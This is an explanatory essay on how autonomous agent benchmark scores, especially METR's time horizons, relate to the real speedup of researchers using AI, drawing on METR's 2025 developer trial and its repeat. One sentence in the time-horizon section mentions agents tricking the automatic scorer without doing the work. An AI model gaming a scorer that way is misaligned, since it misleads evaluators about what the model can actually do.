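# Autonomous AI agent scores and the speedup of researchers who work with AI

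## What an agent's score measures and what uplift measures

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. AI now does part of that work, and two quantities describe how much it contributes. An agent here is a language model that can act through tools such as a code editor and a command line, and its autonomous score is how well it does on a set of tasks with no human help during the task. Uplift is a person's output with AI divided by the same person's output without it. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, 2x means the person gets twice as much done, and anything below 1x means the person gets less done with AI than without it.

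In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues identify capability benchmarks as the main existing data on the automation of AI research, but say it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity amid the frictions of real work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Much of the acceleration it found there came from researchers who used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Estimating the pace of research from the scores of agents working alone therefore requires assuming a link between scores and speedup, and the scores can overstate or understate the speedup.

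### One task done three ways

Speeding up a slow script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) is a small example of real research engineering. Suppose a researcher working without AI needs eight hours to halve the script's running time.

The same researcher could work with an AI model. She asks it where the script wastes time, has it rewrite the part that loads the data, notices that the rewrite broke something, and tells it to try again. This is assistance, in which a person does the task and uses AI throughout, steering and correcting it. If she halves the running time in four hours, her uplift on this task is 2x.

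An agent could also do the whole job without intervention. A researcher who hands over a task and returns only to check the result is delegating. An autonomous score comes from an evaluator giving the agent the same task and having a program grade the result. The agent may do exactly the same things in both cases, but the score measures only the quality of the result, while the uplift from delegation also depends on the hours the researcher spent writing instructions, checking, and redoing what went wrong.

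The example comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up such a script. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. That figure compares one AI with another, so it is not uplift in the sense above. If, hypothetically, Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The pilot also covered only one task.

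Uplift can be measured in several ways, and the resulting figures are not interchangeable. Speed uplift is the time saved on given tasks, while value uplift is the increase in the value of a person's whole output. A researcher who has AI draw twenty charts she would otherwise have skipped can claim a large speed uplift on charts, even though the charts may be worth very little. Researcher uplift is the increase in a researcher's own output, excluding gains from more computing power. R&D speedup is the increase in the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on both labour and computing power. Doubling every researcher's output may not double the pace of progress if experiments still have to wait for chips.

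### How a benchmark scores an agent

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with written instructions, a computer environment to work in, and usually an automatic scorer. The scorer may run tests on the agent's code, or time a script before and after the agent has worked on it. The agent works until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance of time and text, and nobody answers its questions or points out a mistake. Evaluators run each task several times, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each side had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours.

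Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR puts scores on a scale of human working time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for measuring it.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where METR lacks reliable times. METR then runs the agent six times on every task and looks for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer without doing the work. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as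 Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) follow a simple rule:

odds of success = (H / t)^b

Here t is the human time a task takes, H is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are even. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours if b = 1, and 45 minutes if b = 0.5. The horizon therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a bar of 50% leaves out reliability, which is much of what an employer pays for.

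A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with this horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

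### Where METR's horizons stand

The horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), about three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Marcus puts at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current set of tasks. METR also excludes models above 16 hours when it fits its trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same in its own projection.

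METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate an agent's score, it needs some tasks that are too easy for the agent and some that are too hard. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but that still made only 31, and the hardest take about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the tasks did little to limit how high its estimate could go, and the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, who recalled the estimate as about 14 and a half hours, told Lee that one task more or fewer could have made it eight or 20. Longer tasks would help, but Lee estimates that a single timed attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and METR would have to find someone with a month to spare.

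The human times are another weakness. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its staff's network and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. (METR did pay bonuses for speed, though Witkin thinks them too uncertain to matter.) His best evidence, from METR's own appendix, is that the engineers who maintained METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster on issues from that code than the people whose times set the scale. Witkin's conclusion that the graph is worthless goes too far, at least for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. He also found that an error as large as the usual gap between one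 person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 up or down. He could not test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes, so a doubling of the horizon is not the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale.

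*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, came out on 20 November 2026, and its full title also mentions the difficulty of measurement. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of them useful.

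### Reading speed figures

Reports on uplift use both percentages and multiples, and it is easy to make mistakes when converting between them. Speed uplift is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If tasks take 19% longer with AI, the uplift is 1 / 1.19, or 0.84x. If they take 18% less time, it is 1 / 0.82, or 1.22x. The multiple rises faster than the percentage of time saved, so 50% less time is 2x and 90% less is 10x. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early-2025 models slowing experienced open-source developers down and more recent models speeding them up.

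A speedup on one kind of work is also smaller when spread over the whole job. The rule for this is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines that could speed up only part of a program. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose coding takes up half of research time and becomes ten times faster. Research that took 100 hours would then take 55, with 5 hours of coding and 50 of other work, which is a 1.82x speedup. Even if coding became instantaneous, the speedup would be only 2x. If coding took up 90% of research time, making it ten times faster would speed up research by 5.3x.

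The share p matters as much as the agent's speed, and it has to be the share before AI. In the 55-hour version, coding takes up only 9% of the time, so someone who timed researchers after they had adopted AI would conclude that coding hardly mattered. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Writing code belongs mainly to designing experiments, and benchmarks mostly test software engineering. The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If they shift their hours towards tasks that AI has sped up, the formula no longer gives the gain, which then depends on the value of the extra work.

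### Why a solo score can overstate uplift

Suppose a researcher's tasks each take her four hours by hand, and an agent can complete half of them. She delegates every task, spends an hour on each writing instructions and checking the result, and redoes the failures by hand. She spends an average of three hours per task (one hour plus half of four), so her uplift is 1.33x. An agent with a perfect score would give her an uplift of 4x, because she would still spend an hour on each task. This assumes that she can tell good results from bad ones when she checks.

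The time spent checking an agent's work is the most obvious reason its score may not translate into speedup. If instructions and checking take two hours instead of one, the agent saves her no time, though its score is still 50%. A benchmark's scorer checks the work in seconds because someone wrote the scorer beforehand.

Benchmark tasks are also cleaner than real work. METR describes its own as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and Wijk and colleagues warned that theirs had a smaller scope, clearer goals and faster feedback than real research engineering. METR's original paper, as quoted by Witkin, adds that its tasks involve no other agents, few resource limits, few irreversible mistakes and an environment that doesn't change. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in that paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models are long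 out of date, but more recent evidence also suggests that agents do worse on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own AI use to argue that METR's horizon greatly exceeds the length of real research task an AI can complete. If the agent in the example succeeds on only a quarter of the researcher's real tasks, her speedup falls back to 1x.

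Automatic scoring gives credit to code that passes every test, even if a colleague would send it back for being hard to read, badly documented, or a poor fit with the rest of the project. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

The human baseline may also make agents look more capable. METR compares its agents with people who lack prior context on the task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. A researcher who knows the code may need one hour for a job that takes these people four. If she delegated it at the same 50% success rate, with the same hour of instructions and checking, the job would take her an hour and a half on average, an uplift of 0.67x.

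And a good deal of research is not coding at all, so whatever survives these losses still has to pass through Amdahl's law.

### Why a solo score can understate uplift

The same example leaves out most of what a person adds, because it assumes she discards failed attempts, as a pass-or-fail scorer does. A failed attempt is often nearly finished, with one wrong assumption in it. If she can repair the failed attempts in half the time the tasks would take from scratch, her average falls from three hours to two and her uplift rises from 1.33x to 2x, with no change in the agent's score.

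She also chooses which tasks to delegate, whereas a benchmark average covers every task in the set. If the agent succeeds on 90% of one half of her tasks and 10% of the other, its average is 50%. Delegating only the first half gives her a 1.48x speedup, compared with 1.33x for delegating everything. The extra gain depends on her knowing in advance which tasks the agent does well. Success rates do vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rates from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

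Uplift also depends on the context a researcher gives the agent. An agent on a benchmark starts with only the instructions and the files, while a researcher can tell it that a certain library is broken, that her team tried the obvious fix last month, or what the result is for. If a few such sentences raise the agent's success rate on her tasks from 50% to 80%, her uplift goes up to 2.2x. METR acknowledges that its agents, like the people it times, have much less context than professionals have in their daily work.

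A researcher working with an agent can also split a task into pieces. METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split, and an agent that never finishes a four-hour task gets no credit for it. If the researcher understands the problem, she may see that it contains six half-hour jobs the agent does well and an hour of decisions she should make herself.

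## METR's 2025 trial: developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI however they liked, an uplift of 0.84x. METR measured this uplift directly in the first half of 2025. The programmers were slower even though splitting tasks, repairing near misses and supplying context should all help a person get more from an AI model than its solo score suggests.

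### How the trial worked

The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits (recorded changes to the code) each. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. One participant, who wrote about the trial on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

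Each developer listed real issues in their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. METR flipped a simulated coin for each issue to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. Because the developers defined the issues before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several, a problem in studies that count lines of code or finished changes. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and an issue took two hours on average.

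On issues where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in chat, autocomplete and an agent, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. They generally stayed with the task and corrected the model's work, so the trial measured assistance much more than delegation. On the other issues, they could use search engines but no generative AI.

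The trial measured how long developers took to bring their work up to the project's standards. They submitted each result as a pull request (a proposal to add a change to the project), which another contributor typically reviewed, and the time they reported included any fixes the reviewer asked for. They also recorded their screens, and METR labelled 143 hours of the recordings to see how the developers spent their time.

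### The size of the slowdown

The AI issues took 34% longer on average. Part of that was bad luck, because the coin had put slightly harder issues in the AI group, judging by the developers' own estimates. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. For two issues with the same forecast, e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without it. The estimate of e^β was 1.19, or 19% more time with AI. A later update, METR (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, which is an uplift between 0.72x and 0.98x.

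The lower end of that interval is close to no effect. When Becker and colleagues used a method that also allows for chance in which developers took part, the interval became somewhat wider. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed people down at all, but much stronger evidence against a large speedup. Several checks also found a slowdown. It was 25% when the work was timed from screen recordings and 24% when the developers reported their own times on the same issues. About 12% of the issues never got a review, but even under extreme assumptions about how long their fixes would have taken, the slowdown was between 14% and 23%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

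### What the developers believed

The developers' forecasts imply that an issue needing 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. It actually took 119 minutes, though after the trial the developers believed it had taken 80. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and their average predictions come to 61 and 62 minutes, respectively.

The developers were better at telling which issues AI would help with than at judging its overall effect. On issues where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, they were not slower with it, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. A developer with this judgment can choose sensibly which tasks to give to AI and still be wrong about whether it saves time overall. A developer's report of being 1.25x as fast with AI is weak evidence of any speedup.

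People can also underestimate the help they get. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Freelancers in the earlier trial finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with Copilot but guessed that the gain was about 35%. Marking all self-reported speedups down by a fixed amount therefore would not correct them.

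The developers' misjudgment of how AI affected their speed may have caused some of the slowdown. They were free to work without AI, so if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and lost almost no time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which completion times don't measure, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Quentin Anthony, a participant, advises developers to set firm limits on the time they spend with language models, according to The Decoder (2025).

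### The solo scores of the same models

The scores of agents working alone did not suggest a slowdown. In a study of AI-written code, METR (2026) notes that the best models of early 2025 could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on the agent's code. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour.

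An agent with a one-hour horizon completes about a third of two-hour tasks if b = 1 in the horizon formula. A developer who delegated every two-hour task to it and redid the failures by hand would still save time if instructions and checking took less than 40 minutes per task. The developers in the trial had more options than that. The solo score clearly overstated the speedup in this case.

### The authors' explanations

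Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and small subsets of the data, so they call it suggestive.

The developers knew their code very well, so AI had less to contribute. Before the coin flip, they rated how familiar they were with each type of task, and AI slowed them down more on the familiar ones. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code.

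Much of what these developers knew was also not written down where the model could read it. One said that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, and that it was very hard to give the model this kind of context. The size of the projects made things worse. Developers described the model editing unrelated parts of a long file, or making odd changes elsewhere that took time to find and remove.

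The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and sometimes rejected one only after reading, testing and modifying it. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the changes and doing it himself. The projects' high standards meant that even accepted suggestions needed work. All the developers reported modifying AI-written code, 75% read every line of it, and 56% often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time on the AI issues.

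Waiting for the AI took another 4%, and Becker and colleagues consider its effect on the slowdown unclear. If these shares held for an issue that took 119 minutes with AI, reviewing would account for about 11 of the 19 extra minutes and waiting for 5. AI also saved the developers some time coding and searching, so writing prompts and sitting idle must have taken slightly more time than they saved.

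Lack of practice with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 50 hours. The one developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which suggested that practice eventually helps. After the paper appeared, a second developer reported that he also had over 100 hours of experience with Cursor. AI had slowed him down, and including him brought the estimated gain for experienced users to about zero.

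The developers may also have done more work on the issues where they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on those issues, though the difference was not statistically significant, and longer code is not necessarily better. If the extra code was useful, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss in productivity. However, the developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

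### Code that passes the tests but cannot be merged

Maintainers merge a pull request when they accept the change into a project's main code, and they look at much more than whether it works. In August 2025, METR compared the two standards, working code and mergeable code, on 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial, stdlib and Hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them alone, and METR ran its code against tests from the original human solution, which the agent had not seen.

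The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. This is close to the 43% that a one-hour horizon implies for a 1.3-hour task if b = 1, so by this standard the trial's issues were about as hard for the model as METR's benchmark tasks. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make an attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, compared with the 78 minutes the maintainers had taken to write the whole change themselves.

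AI did not save developers time in the trial, although these repair times imply that it should have. A developer who could turn a 78-minute job into a 42-minute repair would have 36 minutes left for writing instructions, waiting, and working out what was wrong. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that METR's staff estimated the repair times with the finished human solution in front of them, while a developer who gets a flawed attempt has to find the flaws first. METR calls the estimates very rough. It also used a simple agent, and says that better tools or instructions written for each project might have narrowed the gap.

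For its second study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to decide whether to accept 296 AI-written pull requests. These covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests.

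METR measures the models against that 68% because it shows how much such decisions vary. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, the model scores 50%, because 34 is half of 68. On this scale, the models score on average about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR had told maintainers to ignore missing tests, so the review was lenient in that respect.

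But the agents had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. A person working with AI can supply the missing feedback, and the time this takes is part of what the 2025 trial measured. METR thinks the gap makes the slowdown only slightly less surprising.

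It is less clear whether the gap is closing. The models improved by about 10 points a year less on maintainers' decisions than on the automatic grader, but this difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if METR includes only models that were the best of their time. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to the merge rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. A commenter in the discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objects that some of the five models were not their makers' flagships and that the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before a jump in quality that many users noticed. Five models are too few to support the blogger's conclusion.

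In June 2026, the AI company Cognition published a benchmark that measures whether maintainers would merge an agent's work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Hyrax is a software vendor reporting another company's result. The tasks are also harder than those METR used, so the figure does not show that agents have become worse at writing mergeable code since 2025.

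### How far the result reaches

Google had run a trial a year earlier and found a speedup. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, randomly assigned 96 of its software engineers to do the same task with or without three AI features. The features completed code as the engineer typed, adjusted pasted code to fit its surroundings, and turned written instructions into code. The task was to add a logging service to an existing change of ten files and 474 lines, and engineers finished when all the tests passed.

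The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After controlling for seniority and how much the engineers normally coded, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a speedup of about 1.27x. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is not statistically significant, though the unadjusted difference between the groups is. They also note that their own team had built the tools they were evaluating.

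The two intervals overlap only between 2% and 3% more time, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The quality of the AI probably doesn't explain it either, since Google's tools were older and simpler than Cursor with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The working conditions differed in ways that fit METR's explanations. Google's engineers were editing code they had never seen, on a task with detailed instructions, and they could stop once the tests passed. METR's developers knew their code better than almost anyone and had to satisfy a reviewer. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), most controlled experiments have found a speedup, while a few found no significant difference or found that developers spent a lot of time verifying the AI's output.

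Becker and colleagues caution that their trial doesn't show that AI slows down most developers. They say AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The issues in the trial were shorter than the developers' usual work, and the trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Developers who relied heavily on AI may have declined to take part, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it.

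The work in the trial also differed from machine-learning research. Only about 40 of the 246 issues came from machine-learning libraries such as scikit-learn and Flair, and maintaining a widely used library is different from running experiments with it. Researchers often write short scripts that nobody else will maintain, so unpolished AI code is less of a problem for them, and the slowdown would probably have been smaller for them even with the same models.

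Those models are now old. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. METR began a repeat trial that August and believes AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026. The 19% slowdown is an estimate of how early-2025 tools affected 16 experts working on code they knew well, not of AI's effect today.

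## METR's repeat trial: developers and tasks that stayed out

METR began a repeat trial in August 2025, and developers seemed to be faster with AI. Ten people from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI, an uplift of 1.22x, whereas the first trial had found a 19% slowdown. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI tools now help. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a trial cannot compare two ways of working if people refuse one.

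METR (2026) has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who worked on 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its change history). METR recruited the 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. The procedure was the same as in the first trial, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had also spread among open-source developers during 2025, so participants could hand over whole tasks more easily than before.

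The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new developers took 4% less, an uplift of 1.04x. Both estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more (1.61x to 0.92x) for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more (1.18x to 0.92x) for the new developers, so a slowdown is possible for either group. METR reports the estimates as speedups of -18% and -4%, where the minus sign means less time.

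Oddly, the new developers gained less than the returning group, even though some of them worked on the kind of small, young project where METR had expected AI to help more. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The returning group's result may also depend on which ten of the original 16 developers came back. If those ten were typical, the time they needed with AI fell within a year from 1.19 to 0.82 times what they needed without it, a 1.45x improvement.

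### Developers who declined

METR had trouble recruiting and keeping developers. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they chose themselves. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

METR concludes that the trial lacked the developers who expect the most from AI, which probably makes the estimated uplift too low. Their absence lowers the estimate only if they also gain the most from AI. Some participants in the first trial said that work takes less effort with AI. A developer may refuse to give it up for that reason alone, and the absence of such developers would not necessarily lower the estimate.

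Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI, but that cutting the pay rate also contributed. Since the pay and the tools changed at the same time, the rise in refusals can't be used to estimate how much the tools improved.

### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes uplift look too low. The evidence for this bias is better than the evidence on missing developers, because participants in the first trial could tell fairly well which tasks AI would help with.

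Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. With AI, she does seven of them 1.1 times as fast and the other three four times as fast. The seven take 12.7 hours and the three take 1.5 hours, so 20 hours of work takes 14.2 hours and the true uplift is 1.41x. If she keeps the three fast tasks out of the trial, METR measures 1.1x. Someone who saw only those three tasks, perhaps because they were the only ones she gave to AI, would find 4x.

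If a better model made the developer four times as fast on a fourth task, her true uplift would rise to 1.55x, but she would probably keep that task out of the trial too, and METR would still measure 1.1x. The bias therefore grows as agents improve, and a trial like this could show no change in uplift while autonomous scores rise.

The way METR averages tasks can push the estimate up instead. The regression in the first trial compared average logarithms of completion times, which gives every task the same weight however many hours AI saves on it. If METR used it again and the developer submitted all ten tasks, the result would be 1.62x, the typical ratio per task, instead of 1.41x, the speedup over her total working hours.

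AI may also change which tasks a developer wants to do. She finishes the ten tasks with 5.8 hours to spare, enough for 11 or 12 more of the kind she does four times as fast with AI. All her work in those 20 hours would have taken 43 hours by hand, a speed uplift of 2.15x. But she would have skipped the extra tasks without AI, so they are probably worth less per hour of hand work than the original ten. If she could have spent the spare time on more of her usual work instead, her value uplift is between 1.41x and 2.15x.

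In its report on a 2026 survey, METR (2026) says that the tasks in both of its trials were plausibly a mixture of those developers would choose given how long tasks took before AI and those they would choose given how long tasks take with AI. Time savings on the first kind would understate the gain in value and savings on the second would overstate it, so a time saving measured on the mixture is hard to interpret.

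### Problems after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This distorts the comparison only if the abandoned tasks would have taken longer than forecast. In the ten-task example, every task takes two hours by hand, so abandoning the three that are fast with AI would not change the no-AI group's two-hour average. In practice, people probably give up on tasks that turn out to be hard, which removes the longest no-AI times and makes uplift look too low.

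Some developers also said that their finished work differed in quality, for example in the code itself or the amount of documentation and testing, depending on whether AI was allowed. METR does not report which condition produced better work, so the measured speedup could be too low or too high. It would be too low if developers spent extra time using AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, and too high if they saved time by accepting rougher code from an agent.

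Developers who used agents found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something unrelated while waiting. Suppose a task needs 20 minutes of a developer's attention and an agent runs for another 40. If she does useful work elsewhere during those 40 minutes but reports the full hour, the trial understates her speedup. If she reports only the 20 minutes, the trial could slightly overstate it, because switching between tasks takes time that would be counted toward the other task. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once, and those people may well be the ones who delegate the most.

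### Why METR calls the estimate a likely lower bound

METR bases this judgment on the developers and tasks missing from the trial, whose absence probably lowers the estimate in both cases. It also says that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

As a rough calculation, if the missing work goes four times as fast with AI, it would have to make up 56% of the returning developers' working time, counted in hours without AI, for their true uplift to be 2x. If it goes ten times as fast, the share would have to be 44%. For the new developers, the figures are 65% and 53%. An average uplift of 2x is therefore hard to reconcile with the trial if only a small part of the work was missing. It would be easier if the missing tasks were few but long, like the 20-hour issues one developer avoided, or if the true effect on the submitted tasks was near the favourable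 end of the confidence interval.

The estimate could be too high by chance. Some developers also told METR that they had shifted towards tasks that suit agents, which raises the time saved more than the value of the work. METR believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

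This makes it hard to use the trial to check autonomous scores. GPT-5 came out in the month the trial began, and its time horizon implies a success rate of about 53% on two-hour tasks if b = 1. With half an hour of instructions and checking per task, delegating every task and redoing the failures would give an uplift of about 1.4x. METR's estimates are lower, but the tasks developers held back are probably the ones agents do best, so the trial's design may explain some of the difference.

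### How much the gains varied

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) uses METR's published data to look for developers and tasks with larger gains. TFD estimates that AI reduced completion time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD gives no confidence intervals for these estimates, and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference. The threshold also favours long tasks, since a small percentage saving on a long task can amount to an hour.

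TFD compared developers using a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate effect of AI for each person but pulls the estimates towards the average, so that a few lucky tasks don't make someone look exceptional. The developer with the largest gain took 25% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.33x.

TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave an estimated 20% reduction in task time, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup, but the result is not an upper limit, because the missing tasks could be unlike any in the sample. The developer who described jobs taking two hours instead of 20, a 90% reduction, was avoiding submitting them. The reanalysis does show that the remaining developers and tasks included no hidden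 group with very large gains.

### Other ways to run the trial

METR's proposals include a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. A developer might refuse to give up AI on half of her tasks for months but agree to do it for a week. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, as in the first trial, raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would increase the cost from $80,000 to $240,000. A short trial also makes it easier for developers to save the tasks that suit AI until the trial ends, and it excludes projects that take longer than the trial.

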